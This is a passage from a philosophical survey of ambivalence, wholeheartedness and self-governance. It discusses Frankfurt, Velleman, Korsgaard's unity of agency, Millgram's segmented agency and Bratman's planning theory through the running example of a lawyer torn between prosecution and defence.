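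| Response | What the person does | What Ines would do | Wholehearted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Chooses one option and gives the other no more weight | Becomes a prosecutor and stops caring about defence work | Yes |
| Transformation | Chooses a compromise and gives no weight to what it leaves out | Joins a unit that investigates doubtful convictions | Yes |
| Residual ambivalence | Chooses one option or a compromise, but feels a loss | Becomes a prosecutor and misses what defence work would have offered | No |
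| Division | Pursues both options separately and stops comparing them | Prosecutes in one county, defends in another, and never asks which is better | Yes, about each |
| Radical ambivalence | Pursues both options separately and goes on trying to compare them | Does both jobs and keeps asking which is better | No |

Gunnarsson defends radical ambivalence, arguing that for some people torn between two ways of life, it is the only way to be true to themselves. Rejection and compromise both require such a person to give up part of who she currently is. Residual ambivalence does too, though she also notices the loss. Division lets her keep both ways of life, but she has to stop trying to choose between them, and that effort is also part of who she is.

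He insists that such a life is possible. His Brasco is a policeman in Berlin on workdays and a criminal in New York on weekends, so he never undoes in one city what he did in the other. If he sees a crime while on duty, he stops deliberating about which life is better and makes the arrest. He returns to the question later, when he has a quiet hour.

This shows that ambivalence needn't make a person's actions hesitant or pointless. But Gunnarsson's argument about being true to oneself has a weakness. He describes the ambivalent person as committed to reaching a verdict. If Ines eventually reaches one, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do, and it would be odd to accuse her of betraying herself. Gunnarsson allows that a person may simply stop being ambivalent, but he objects to demanding that she give up her ambivalence while she still has it. That objection is reasonable, but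 it is a much stronger argument against forcing a resolution than against hoping for one.

Being true to oneself also differs from governing oneself, and Gunnarsson sets the question of autonomy aside. Velleman describes a man who laughs at what he thinks he is supposed to find funny and shows concern for what he thinks he is supposed to care about. This man is inauthentic, but if anything he controls himself too tightly. So even if radical ambivalence is the most honest life open to Brasco, he may not be governing himself well by living it.

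### Whether there is any fact about where she stands

Frankfurt's deepest objection is that ambivalence prevents there from being a definite truth about what a person wants, rather than merely keeping her from knowing it. He therefore called ambivalence "an enemy of truth."

Feldman and Hazlett answer with the example of Eddie, who is going bald. For a while there is no fact about whether he is bald, but his life doesn't get worse when this period begins or better when it ends. This reply works for questions about how well a person's life is going, but it doesn't help with self-governance. If there is no fact about where Ines stands, she seems to have no standpoint to act from, whereas Eddie's ability to act doesn't depend on whether he is bald.

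A better reply starts by distinguishing the things that "part of her wants this and part of her doesn't" can mean. Feldman and Hazlett describe four possibilities for Sergio, who has been seeing David for a few months. David is fun to be with, but he gets annoyed whenever Sergio wants to discuss ideas. Sergio may alternate between loving David and not loving him, love him in some respects but not in others, or love him only mildly. The fourth possibility is that there is no fact about whether Sergio loves David. Only this last possibility involves a missing fact. If Ines admires prosecutors for standing by victims and defenders for standing by the accused, there are still facts about what she values.

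Gunnarsson goes further and claims that a radically ambivalent person has a clear identity. She embraces two ways of life and is determined to find out which is right for her. Frankfurt and Korsgaard would say that she hasn't yet made herself into anyone in particular on this matter, because she hasn't sided with one way of life or found a compromise. Gunnarsson thinks they ask too much, since the person has already adopted some of her desires and rejected others.

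He seems right about who Ines is. But a standpoint, in the sense that matters for self-governance, has to settle a practical question. Describing her as someone with two loves doesn't settle which offer she should accept, so at 27 she has no standpoint on that one question.

Ines does have a standpoint on most of the related questions, however. Swindell notes that a person can be ambivalent between the beach and the park while being sure that she wants to spend the afternoon at one of them and not at the bookstore. In the same way, Ines may know that she wants to work in criminal law, that she won't hide evidence for either side, and that she would rather wait than choose for the salary. She governs herself when she acts on these attitudes, and because they rule out most of what she could do next year, the gap in her standpoint is narrow.

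She may even have a settled view about the conflict itself. Frankfurt denied that anyone can wholeheartedly want to be ambivalent. But it seems Ines could accept both of her attractions without reservation and be sure that she wants to keep them. She would then be wholehearted about caring for both, though not about which to act on. This would give her some guidance, since she would have reason not to talk herself out of either one and to take seriously any job that leaves room for both. But if no such job existed, she would still have to pick.

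### The Rat Man and the cost of disowning a motive

Even if ambivalence leaves a person somewhat less self-governing, it doesn't necessarily follow that she should resolve it as Frankfurt suggested, by siding with one motive and rejecting the other. Velleman argues that this remedy can be worse than the ambivalence, and he cites Freud's patient known as the Rat Man as evidence.

The Rat Man loved his father desperately and hated him violently. He would do something and then undo it, or think something and then contradict it, and Freud attributed these symptoms to a personality split between love and hate. But Freud blamed the illness on how the patient dealt with his hatred, so the case supports Frankfurt less than it first seems to. The Rat Man acknowledged only the love. He often had thoughts of his father coming to harm, but insisted that they were only "trains of thought", not wishes.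 He turned his hostile feelings on himself and on Freud. He once described a criminal act that he clearly remembered committing, yet he didn't recognise himself as the person who did it.

Velleman concludes that the Rat Man suffered "not from the disease of ambivalence, but from something like Frankfurt's cure." In his view, the Rat Man should have accepted his hostility as his own and let it mix with his love, which might have softened it. Velleman adds that this is clear without Freud's theories, since most people love their parents but keep some anger towards them, and anger that people disown tends to come out in worse ways. He suspects that wholeheartedness appeals to people largely because their own mixed emotions frighten them.

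As Velleman acknowledges, Frankfurt never recommended repression. He wanted people to reject a motive consciously, whereas the Rat Man hid his motive from himself. But Frankfurt later made this distinction harder to maintain. In lectures he gave in 2004, three years after Velleman's essay first appeared, he described how people push away unacceptable desires by setting up "barriers of repression and inhibition," sometimes without being aware of it.

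In *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, Davenport (2015), a philosopher who builds on both Frankfurt and Søren Kierkegaard, defends Frankfurt's view. He agrees that Frankfurt was unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression, but argues that criticism like Velleman's misses the most compelling version of the view, which is best drawn from Frankfurt's earlier work. That work suggests how wholeheartedness and repression differ. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, a person becomes wholehearted by making up her mind. She can hardly do that against a motive she won't admit to having, so by this standard the Rat Man never became wholehearted.

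The defence answers the charge that wholeheartedness is simply repression. It is less successful against Velleman's broader point that some motives are too much a part of a person's life to disown, even with full awareness. Frankfurt imagines a father who feels a sudden urge to kill the son he adores, with no evident connection to anything going on between them. Disowning that urge seems entirely healthy. The Rat Man's hatred was different because it belonged to his relationship with his father. If he had consciously declared it no part of himself, he would have been more honest than he was, but still wrong about himself.

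Lippitt raises a similar problem in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, arguing that one important kind of forgiveness, whether of others or of oneself, inherently involves ambivalence, which an account based on wholeheartedness can't easily accommodate. Suppose Ines forgives a friend who lied to her. She may still think the lie was wrong and feel some of the old anger. If none of that anger remained, it might be more accurate to say that she had forgotten.

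Davenport himself asks less of ordinary agents than this dispute might suggest. As Lippitt reports, he distinguishes five levels of unity in a life, each necessary but not sufficient for the next. Anyone who carries responsibilities through extended plans has a kind of unity near the bottom. A steady devotion to people, projects and ideals is higher up, and the level above that develops Frankfurt's idea of wholeheartedness. So even a committed defender of wholeheartedness can grant that Ines plans and runs her life at 27. Davenport treats wholeheartedness as a goal for such a life, which fits the reading of unity as an ideal much better than as a threshold.

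### Distress, wellbeing and self-governance

Ambivalence is not necessarily bad for people just because it often hurts. Feldman and Hazlett point out that exercise also hurts and philosophical inquiry is frustrating, yet people are often better off for doing them. Wholeheartedness can be painful too. If Sergio firmly decided to leave David but still longed for him, he would suffer from a desire he had disowned, which might be worse than having two desires he accepts.

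They reject the idea that wholeheartedness is normally the better bet, and they think a recognisable pattern of exceptions is enough to refute it. They don't claim that ambivalence is always better. Driving on the right may be safer on most of the world's roads, but nobody should conclude that it is the better bet everywhere, because Britain isn't a freak exception. Sergio's case belongs to one such pattern. If he loved David wholeheartedly, he might stop seeing David's faults, as many lovers do, and other people in his position have ignored a partner's violence or drug addiction.

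We would learn less about self-governance from happiness surveys than it might seem. Suppose psychologists asked a thousand people to list their goals and rate how much those goals conflicted, and found that people with more conflict were less happy. Much of the conflict would probably be of the two-burgers kind, in which goals compete for time or money. We also couldn't tell which came first, since people in a low mood may find it harder to see how their goals fit together. And a link between conflict and unhappiness would not establish a link between conflict and poor self-governance. The brainwashed Ines, for instance, would report almost no conflict and might well be content.

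Such a survey could still point to an indirect danger. Someone worn out after months of wavering may accept whichever offer arrives on a bad day. To find out whether ambivalence leads to such choices, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and record whether they carried out their decisions, and why they changed them, separately from how they felt.

### When being undivided is the defect

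Unificationists think that ambivalence threatens a person's autonomy, her integrity and the meaning she finds in her life. Coates argues that all three require normative competence, which is roughly the ability to recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on what she does. Many situations involve strong reasons on both sides, so a competent person will often be ambivalent. If that is right, wholeheartedness in such a situation can itself be a defect, because it suggests that she has missed some of those reasons.

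If Agamemnon had killed Iphigenia with no inclination to spare her, he would have been more unified, but few people would think that he had exercised his agency better. Feldman and Hazlett similarly see John's ambivalence as a virtuous sensitivity to goods that really do conflict, and as protection against fanaticism on either side.

A defender of Frankfurt can object that someone can see the reasons on both sides without being torn between them, just as a judge can recognise the merits of the losing argument and still rule without reservation. Feldman and Hazlett consider a version of this objection, that Sergio could love David wholeheartedly while remaining aware of David's flaws. They reply that what matters is how Sergio would actually be if he were wholehearted, and that he might well love David blindly. This claim about what people tend to be like supports the view that ambivalence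 often accompanies good judgment, but it doesn't show that good judgment needs ambivalence.

The objection is more convincing for judges than for people like John. A judge's job is to apply the law, and she needn't love the side that loses. John cares about whales as well as knowing that they have value, and caring about something involves wanting to protect it. He can decide to join the hunt, but if he then felt no reluctance, it would be fair to wonder whether he still cared.

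At 22, Ines was wholly committed to prosecution, but perhaps she had never met anyone facing a prison sentence. By 27 she has sat with victims and defendants, and she can no longer abandon either group. She is less unified, and for now she has no settled answer to act on about which job to take. But her answer at 22 was settled partly because she had seen only one side, and she couldn't have returned to it at 27 without ignoring some of what she had learned.

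## Whether acting at all requires a unified agent

Ines at 27 can't choose between two jobs, but she still catches the bus, argues with her landlord and cooks dinner. Korsgaard thinks even cooking dinner takes a kind of unity. On her view, someone who isn't one agent doesn't act at all, rather than merely governing herself badly. Things may still go on inside her, and her body may move.

### One body to act with

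Korsgaard began the argument in 1989, in her reply to Parfit. Ten years later, Korsgaard (1999), in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, added a theory of what makes a movement an action, and her 2009 book *Self-constitution* develops it at length. Together they give this argument:

1. A person has many desires, interests and loyalties, and they often pull in different directions.
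2. She has only one body. If each motive sent its own orders to her limbs, none of them would have its effect.
3. To do anything, she therefore has to settle her conflicts somehow.
4. While she deliberates, she can't think of herself as waiting to see which desire wins. She takes herself to be choosing for reasons, so she must identify with some principle or way of choosing.
5. Most of what matters to her takes time, so she must also treat whoever occupies her body later as the same agent.
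6. A movement is her action only if it comes from her as a whole, and not from something at work in her.
7. Without a principle of choice there is no whole for it to come from, only a heap of impulses.
8. So she has to be unified in order to act, and she unifies herself by choosing on a principle.

The first three steps are hard to deny, but they establish little. Having one body means only that a conflict has to end in some way. A cat that is both hungry and frightened will either come to the bowl or stay under the bed. Korsgaard herself describes a hunting animal that "knows exactly what she is doing" as she stalks her prey, and the animal does this without consulting a principle.

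People differ from cats at step 4, which concerns how things look to someone who is deliberating. Korsgaard allows that the strongest desire may always win, but argues that nobody can make a choice while thinking of it that way. *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly 2008) criticises Kantian replies to Parfit that rely on this gap between metaphysical conclusions and what we must assume when deliberating. One worry about such replies is that a person might have to think of herself as a single lasting agent and still be mistaken. That matters less for agency than for survival, since people plainly do coordinate their actions.

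The fifth step supports much less unity than it seems to. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." But she makes this depend partly on people's wish for long-term plans and relationships, and someone could have few of these. She also argues that even a trivial choice carries a person some way into the future, so there is no merely present self. That seems right, but Ines has to be one agent for only about five minutes to boil an egg, and for several years to qualify as a lawyer. Neither gives her a reason to have the same aims at 60 as she had at 22.

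Korsgaard also accepts that there are agents of different sizes. A company can act, and so can two people who communicate well enough to do something together. But a committee can be a single agent when it hires someone, even if its members do nothing together for the rest of the year. If such temporary unity is enough for a committee to act, we need a further argument that a person must be one agent across all her roles, not just within each of them.

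### The soul as a city

Korsgaard takes steps 6 and 7 from Plato's *Republic*, which compares the soul to a city with three classes. The rulers make decisions, soldiers enforce them, and farmers, craftsmen and traders supply what the city needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit (the source of anger and indignation) and appetite. On Korsgaard's reading, appetite proposes an action, reason accepts or rejects it, and spirit carries out reason's decision.

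A constitution assigns these jobs and so determines which actions belong to the city. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta hasn't gone to war unless the attacker is a soldier under the rulers' orders. Korsgaard thinks that, similarly, what a person does is her own action only if it came about through her constitution. Otherwise it is only the work of something inside her.

Korsgaard objects that the "combat model," in which reason and passion fight and the stronger one wins, leaves no place for the person. If the person is merely where the fight happens, her actions are no more hers than her blushes are. If she stands apart and picks the winner, it is unclear what she is or how she picks.

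This gives a new explanation of why some motives speak for a person and others don't. Sparta's rulers speak for Sparta because of the office they hold, even if they aren't the most typical Spartans or the most attached to the place. Similarly, reason has authority over a person because of its role, whether or not she regards it as her real self.

However, reasoning about what to do requires reasons to weigh, and many of these come from what Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, calls practical identities. These are descriptions under which a person values herself, such as being someone's friend or a member of a profession. Ines, a public defender, has reason to keep a client's confession secret, and as a sister she also has reason to drop everything when her brother rings in trouble. If he rings during a trial, neither identity determines which should give way, so she needs some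 way to decide between them. She can find one when the phone rings, without having ranked all her roles in advance.

### Reasons that hold only once

Korsgaard argues for step 7 by imagining someone who acts without any principle, on a reason that applies to this occasion and has no implications for any other. This person can't be following the rule "do whatever I feel like," since that is already a general principle. She can only give herself over to each impulse as it arrives. Korsgaard concludes that nothing would then distinguish her from her impulses, so there would be no agent to act.

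The principle an agent needs can be very specific, and she can adopt a new one for every occasion if the occasions really differ. She can also hold it provisionally, expecting to revise it when she meets a case she hadn't thought of. In Korsgaard's example, wanting to be a doctor seems a good enough reason to become one until we imagine a society in which everybody wants to be a doctor and nothing else. We then have to add the condition that society needs more doctors.

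Ines can therefore move from prosecution to defence without losing this kind of unity, as long as she thinks something justifies the move. The woman who is devoted to law on Monday and the cello on Tuesday may lose it. If she drops Monday's commitment without thinking she needs a reason, she comes close to the person Korsgaard says can't act, even though she might practise the cello very competently all day.

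*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a 2011 review of Korsgaard's book, gives a more systematic reason for doubt, using the example of a child who wants his blanket. He knows it is one blanket among many, but an exact copy wouldn't do. An adult's attitude to her own motives can be like that. The mother who can't bring herself to give up her child for adoption may want her love for this child to move her now. She needn't have any view about what other mothers should do, or about what she should do with another child. Yet it is hard to see her as a spectator of her own behaviour.

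Korsgaard could reply that if this mother reflected further, she would see her love as just another force acting on her. But as the review points out, she could equally step back from a principle and see her attachment to it in the same way. The demand for generality therefore seems too strong. The mother does need enough coordination to put down the pen, leave the office and take the child home.

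### Acting badly and failing to act

In the *Republic*, Socrates argues that a gang of thieves can't achieve anything if its members cheat one another. He infers that a completely unjust person, whose parts are similarly in conflict, can't achieve anything either. Korsgaard admits that this seems false, since unjust people accomplish things all the time. It also threatens her theory, because if only a unified person can act, and unity requires justice, then there are no bad actions for anyone to be responsible for.

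Korsgaard answers with a comparison to houses. A house is a shelter that people can live in, so one with a leaking roof is bad as a house. It is still a house, although if enough of it were missing it would be only a pile of materials. A builder who puts up a leaky house is doing the same thing as good builders, but doing it badly. For Korsgaard, bad action is likewise "defective" action. Everyone who acts must try to make herself into a single agent, and the person who acts badly does this poorly.

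One of her examples is Harriet, based on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet has a normal mind and full legal rights, but whenever she faces an important decision, she asks Emma what to do and does it. Harriet's choices are her own, so she does act, but her choices are defective because she lets someone else's judgment rule her.

Plato's account of bad cities supplies several more. A person who lives for honour may be unable to surrender when surrender would be best. A miserly person suppresses his expensive desires until he meets a strong enough temptation. Both stay unified only if they are lucky in their circumstances. The same is true of the "democratic" person, who gives each desire its turn. Korsgaard illustrates this type with Jeremy, a student who sits down one evening to revise for an exam. He feels restless and goes for a walk. He enters a shop for a book he saw in the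 window, but before he can find it a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study.

Jeremy has wasted his evening, but the 2011 review asks in what sense he is disunified. He faithfully follows the principle of doing whatever he most wants at the time. A much better person could have the same evening. If the book were a rare edition his father had long wanted, and the friend were someone he was in love with, he might have had a good reason for each change of plan and still have ended up with a headache and no book.

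According to the review, the meaning of "unity" changes partway through Korsgaard's argument. At first, being unified means having some principle of choice, which a person either has or lacks. To explain bad action, Korsgaard needs a kind of unity that comes in degrees, so she turns to how well the principle holds a person together. Showing that agents need unity in the first sense doesn't show that they need more of it in the second. The review compares this to arguing that a constitution that separates the powers of government must be defective, because constitutions need unity and this one deliberately divides those powers.

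The tyrant makes the difficulty worse. Plato considers his soul the worst of all, yet it is ruled by a single obsession, so he is in one way extremely unified, like Ines after the cult has reshaped her. Korsgaard concedes that his unity isn't fragile in the way Jeremy's is. She suggests that he resembles someone who organises everything around a delusion and loses his hold on reality as a result, but she calls this only a sketch. It also seems to make his defect a matter of his relation to the world rather than a lack of unity. Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, argues that Korsgaard's theory can't adequately account for evil.

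Korsgaard agrees that badly unified people can act. But she wouldn't call unity an optional ideal, because in her view anyone who acts is already aiming at it, just as anyone who builds a house is aiming at a sound roof. If the review is right, her argument supports this conclusion only for a minimal kind of unity. The richer kind might be a good quality for an agent to have, like imagination or agility, but one that people can act without.

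The theory also gives little help to someone who is torn. Ines could become a more unified agent by taking either the prosecutor's job or the defender's, so telling her to unify herself doesn't help her choose. She would do better to think about her own circumstances and what each job would involve.

### Moving from one way of life to another

In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram (2013) doubts that a good life needs a single pattern of goals. His main target is Bratman's theory of long-term policies, but he puts Korsgaard's account of constitutions in the same family. He thinks these theories share a picture of a creature that has fitted its aims and judgments into one consistent whole and acts accordingly.

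Millgram calls human agency "segmented" because he thinks each stretch of a life can be well organised without the same aims running through all of them. He attributes this to how people make a living. Other species specialise by evolving traits such as longer necks over many generations. People specialise by learning the standards of a niche, usually a job or a social role, and when the niche closes or stops suiting them, they learn another. An academic philosopher knows which journals matter and which departments rank highest. If she becomes a media consultant, that knowledge is almost useless to her, and she may do better if she forgets it quickly.

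Moves between segments are a problem for theories of unity because the old standards often can't guide them. Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s who trusts his old supervisor's advice, ignores outlandish rumours and keeps politics out of his career decisions. These principles have been sensible, but his supervisor now tells him that things are bound to get better, and he will probably die if he keeps to his principles. If he flees, he goes against the principles that are supposed to represent his own standpoint, yet it would be absurd to say that he had stopped governing himself. Millgram thinks people in his position are thinking for themselves if anyone is.

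Millgram argues that the professor may not have been able to find a better principle that also covered emergencies, because even if every situation has a suitable policy, it doesn't follow that one policy suits them all. A person also can't have thought carefully about what she couldn't foresee.

Korsgaard can reply that, on her view, principles are provisional. The professor's rule about rumours applied unless there was good reason to make an exception, and he now had such a reason. This reply works as long as he can still recognise the reason. But Millgram claims that people are sometimes wrong even about what would be a good reason to change their minds. In his view, a signal such as frustration or boredom often gets them out, and afterwards they may say that they never really chose to leave and that "it just kind of happened."

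Boredom also drives people out of marriages and jobs they should have stayed in, so we need a way to tell a well-managed exit from an impulsive one. Millgram says he doesn't yet have a full account of this. His argument is convincing about whole lives, but it weakens the claim that a single action needs unity much less. To escape, the professor must raise money, get a visa and catch a train, and he can't do that if he keeps undoing his own preparations. Millgram also expects a great deal of coordination within each segment.

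### Being different selves in different places

Segments can also overlap. Millgram notes that people often occupy more than one niche, that the standards of these niches may have no common measure, and that a person's activities in them may even work against each other. María Lugones, a philosopher who was born in Argentina and worked in the United States, described such a life in a 1987 essay. She was playful in some of the communities she moved between and not in others. She thought she was a different person in each, rather than showing her true character in one and wearing a mask in the other, and that in each she could remember being the other person.

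Lugones plainly acts in both communities, so acting doesn't require being the same self everywhere. It is harder to tell whether she governs herself less than someone who is the same everywhere. She would have trouble with a decision that affected both communities if she couldn't consider in one what she cared about in the other, but she can, because she remembers both. She may even have an advantage, since knowing how she seems in each community makes her less likely to accept either one's picture of her without question.

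People with dissociative identity disorder can lose that memory. They have two or more distinct personality states, along with gaps in memory too large to be ordinary forgetting. Suppose that a woman in one state applies for a nursing course. Weeks later, in another state, she finds the letter of acceptance, has no idea where it came from and turns the place down. Filling in the form and writing the refusal both took knowledge, purpose and physical control, so it would be strange to deny that they were actions. Yet she hasn't changed her mind about nursing in the way that Ines changed hers about prosecution, because she refused the place without taking account of whatever had led her to apply.

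The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Steve Matthews discuss the disorder as a test of the Kantian emphasis on unity. They argue that it is best understood as a breakdown in one person's agency, not as several people sharing a body. The nursing case supports them on what it takes to run a life, since a woman who keeps undoing her own plans without knowing it can't govern herself well over time. But the case is awkward for step 6 of Korsgaard's argument, because the application came from one state and not from the woman as a whole. Korsgaard could call the application a defective action, but she would then have to accept that an action can come from much less than the whole person.

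Most people vary in much milder ways. In a 1993 study by the psychologist Eileen Donahue and her colleagues, students rated their own personalities in five roles, including friend, student and romantic partner. Those whose ratings differed more between roles tended to be more depressed and to have lower self-esteem, and a further study of middle-aged women found a similar pattern. Kennon Sheldon and his colleagues reported in 1997 that consistency across roles was associated with wellbeing, but that feeling authentic in those roles was separately associated with it too.

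Part of this link may come from how researchers measure consistency. A woman who gives herself top marks for cheerfulness in every role has no room to vary, while someone who scores in the middle has plenty. Brendan Baird and two colleagues argued in 2006 that the link between variability and low wellbeing largely disappears once researchers correct for such effects.

As with inner conflict, even a solid link between inconsistency across roles and low wellbeing would be little evidence about self-governance, and a person's consistency score is a poor measure of it too. Jeremy might rate himself as equally restless with his friends, parents and tutors, and so score as perfectly consistent. Ines at 32 is combative in court and patient with her brother, and she would score as more divided than he does. It would be a more serious failing if she promised her brother on Sunday that she would visit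 him on Thursday, and by Thursday, in court, she gave the promise no weight.

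## How plans connect a person's actions over time

Ines can promise on Sunday to visit her brother on Thursday only if her decisions on one day affect what she does on another. Bratman thinks plans provide this connection. On his account, the unity that matters over time is a connection between a person's intentions, and it can last even if the person changes a good deal.

### What a plan does

*A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality* (Altner, 2021) gives the example of Ann, who intends to go to South Korea over the summer. Her decision settles where she is going, so she stops thinking about a hiking trip in Sweden. It also lets her colleague Bob arrange his holiday for the same weeks, so he won't be alone in the office.

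Ann's plan is partial because she has decided where to go but not how to get there or where to stay. Bratman says that plans pose problems about means, which the person has to solve as the time approaches. Plans also filter the possible solutions. If Ann hears about a language course that would use up all her leave in June, she can rule it out without comparing its merits with the trip's.

A person must be able to carry out all her plans together, but she need not be able to satisfy all her desires. Ann can reasonably want to visit both Korea and Sweden while knowing that she has time for only one, but it would be a mistake for her to intend to visit both.

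Plans also persist by default. Millgram, in his review *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, describes Timna, who plans to study for the next couple of hours and so doesn't need to consider going to the cinema or the gym. People can't reconsider everything all the time, which was Bratman's original reason for thinking that plans should be stable. But stability has limits. In another of Altner's examples, Ann chooses computer science because she expects it to be the easiest degree, then does badly in her first exams, which gives her a reason to reconsider her choice.

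### Policies about what counts as a reason

Some plans are policies, which cover recurring situations. Bratman is especially interested in what he calls self-governing policies, which concern how much weight to give a consideration in deliberation. Ines might have a policy of ignoring a client's past convictions when she decides how hard to work on a case. She may still feel some distaste for a man with a long record, but she doesn't treat it as a reason to do less for him.

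This offers a new explanation of why some attitudes speak for a person. Ferrero (2008) explains in *What good is a diachronic will* that Bratman thinks such a policy speaks for Ines partly because it helps create the psychological connections that, on theories descended from John Locke's, make her the same person from year to year. Its authority therefore doesn't depend on its being a higher-order desire.

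Ferrero doubts that policies deserve this central role. Someone who lives from one short project to the next may have few stable policies and yet take a clear stand on her present motives. He thinks particular plans do as much as policies to hold together a life with longer projects. Ines's determination to see one client's appeal through may reveal at least as much about where she stands as her general policy about clients. Bratman can accept some of this, since he includes particular plans as well as policies in a person's standpoint. But that makes it less clear why policies about weights should have a special place.

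### Four conditions

Bratman proposes four conditions for a robust form of self-governance over time:

1. The person is engaged in a planned activity that takes time. The plan determines the relevant period, which often includes the time when she will look back on what she did.
2. She governs herself at each relevant time along the way.
3. Her intentions at these times connect in the way that is typical of someone carrying out a plan.
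4. Governing herself over time is one of her ends, meaning something she cares about for its own sake.

The period in the first condition may be an evening or several years. The model doesn't apply to some actions. If Ines scratches an itch without thinking, for example, it isn't clear what it would mean to ask whether she governed herself over time.

The second condition is necessary because planning alone is not enough for self-governance. Hinchman mentions an unwilling addict who plans. Such an addict might put money aside on Monday, call his dealer on Wednesday and cross the city on Friday. His intentions are connected, but they don't express where he stands. The woman who wakes up each day with a new and harmonious outlook may meet the second condition every day, but she fails the third.

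The need for the end in the fourth condition is less obvious. Bratman adds it because, when the time comes to act, a person's other concerns may no longer favour her plan, as in cases of temptation, or may leave the matter open. She then needs something in her present standpoint that gives weight to her earlier decision. He considers a simple wish to be steadfast, but worries that this would be only a concern for mental tidiness. Wanting to govern one's own life seems more worthwhile.

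This end applies only if the person is already carrying out a plan and her standpoint, with this end included, would support continuing. Her other concerns can outweigh it. It is not an end of governing oneself as much as possible, which, as Bratman notes, would count against taking a nap. The later time in the first condition also matters, because Bratman uses expected regret to explain why the end doesn't support every plan. For example, it doesn't support the plan in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to drink something disgusting after the reward for intending to drink it has already arrived.

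### Acting together with oneself

Bratman first argued for the third condition on the grounds that the function of plans is to settle questions, and that self-governance over time consists partly in plans performing their function. He now considers this argument inconclusive. A critic can reply that the function of plans is only to settle questions for as long as the person thinks the balance of reasons strongly favours the plan.

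His second argument compares one person acting over time with several people acting together. On his theory of shared agency, people act together when their intentions are related in five ways, and he finds similar relations within one person's planned activity. His example is someone who expects to be short of time at an evening interview and decides beforehand how to answer certain questions. The comparison also applies to Ines if she plans on Monday how to question a witness on Thursday.

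| Relation | Ines and a colleague defend a client together | Ines plans on Monday and acts on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocking intentions | Each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention | On Monday she intends to act through her intention on Thursday, and on Thursday she intends to follow through on Monday's |
| Meshing sub-plans | Each adjusts to the other, and their detailed plans fit together | The details she adds on Thursday fit the outline she made on Monday |
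| Interdependence | Each would give up the intention if the other did, and both know it | On Monday she relies on still having the intention on Thursday, and on Thursday she has it because of Monday |
| Expected success | Each believes they will do it if they keep their intentions | On both days she believes she will do it if she keeps her intention |
| Openness | They both know all this | She can normally tell all this about herself |

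The parallel is only partial, because a person's earlier actions can influence her later ones but not the other way round. Two colleagues can each respond to what the other does, whereas on Monday Ines can only anticipate what she will do on Thursday. Bratman finds a closer match in the building of a cathedral over several generations, where later masons can respond to earlier ones but not vice versa.

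For the same reason, Bratman rejects the economist and philosopher Edward McClennen's suggestion that a person's earlier and later selves strike a bargain. By the time the later self keeps or breaks the bargain, the earlier one is no longer there to respond. Bratman also doesn't think there are literally two selves. For him, "acting together" with oneself is a metaphor for how the parts of one agent's activity connect.

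In *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, Nefsky and Tenenbaum suspect that the metaphor of earlier and later selves with interlocking intentions is misleading. If Ines forms an intention on Monday and keeps it until Thursday, she may have only one intention, with no second one for it to interlock with. The metaphor also makes it seem puzzling that anyone can follow a plan without obeying an earlier self. Some philosophers, including Velleman, have tried to solve this puzzle by arguing that a decision gives one's later self a new reason to act.

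Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that there is no puzzle. Someone who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, and walks to the restaurant at noon, is following her own decision. Appealing to a new reason would also misdescribe what she does, since she eats the burrito because it is delicious, not to honour that decision. New reasons also don't guarantee freedom from control, since a robber who demands your money or your life gives you a reason to hand over the money.

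They are right that following a plan isn't normally a kind of obedience. But Bratman could drop the idea of two interlocking intentions and still say that people who keep their intentions have more connected lives. The comparison with shared agency has another weakness. Ines's colleague would leave her stranded in court if he suddenly adopted a different defence, but if Ines changes her own mind on Wednesday, there is nobody on Monday for her to leave stranded. So the comparison describes how plans connect a person's actions better than it explains why breaking the connection would be a failure of self-governance.

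### Sartre's student and the law student

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight with the Free French. In Bratman's version, the student first decides to stay. Later he reconsiders and, with no new reason, decides to fight. At both times he sees the values at stake as non-comparable, so he can't conclude that one outweighs the other or that they are equal.

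He governs himself at each time, because each decision rests on something he values and doesn't consider outweighed. But he has shuffled, meaning he switched from one adequate option to another without a new reason. Bratman concludes that this makes him less self-governing over time than if he had stayed with his mother.

The student might have kept a more general plan throughout, such as a plan to take duties of loyalty seriously, which would preserve some connection between his decisions. But he could have kept both that plan and his plan to stay while governing himself at each time, so dropping the plan to stay still counts against his self-governance. Bratman needs this qualification because nearly everyone has some very general plan, such as doing something worthwhile with their life. If keeping such a plan were enough, shuffling would hardly ever make anyone less self-governing.

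Bratman contrasts this with a law student who planned to concentrate on criminal law but changes to tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs such as negligence. She still plans to earn a law degree. If new information gives her conclusive reason to change, staying with criminal law would be stubborn, and she wouldn't be governing herself when she made that choice. Changing therefore doesn't make her less self-governing. If she thought the two subjects equally good and changed on a whim, she would be more like Sartre's student, though with less at stake.

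Ines could resemble either of them. Suppose that at 27 she accepts the public defender's offer in March, turns it down in April to work for the prosecutor, and asks for the defender's job back in May. She has learned nothing new, and each job attracts her as much as ever. Each time, she acts on something she cares about, but like Sartre's student she undoes her own decisions. If instead she kept her plan to practise criminal law, and moved from prosecution to defence because of what she learned about prison and the people who go there, then on Bratman's model the change needn't have made her any less self-governing.

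The model therefore allows a person to change a lot. Ines can lose her taste for late nights without affecting any plan that matters to her. New beliefs can justify changing her plans. Her values can also change while a plan stays the same. Someone might start a law degree for status and finish it to help people, yet each year's intentions could still build on those of the year before.

People can also give up their plans altogether. Bratman quotes Sartre's remark that sometimes "the prior project collapses into the past" as a new one replaces it. If Ines left the law to play the cello, her self-governance in her legal career would end, but she could still be governing herself when she left. Whether she governs herself over time therefore depends on which planned activity we consider, and there may be no single answer for her whole life.

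This makes the model less vulnerable to the objection that people's lives are divided into segments with different standards. But in a note to *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman calls Millgram's *Segmented Agency* "a deep challenge" to his account of self-governance.

### Whether shuffling is irrational

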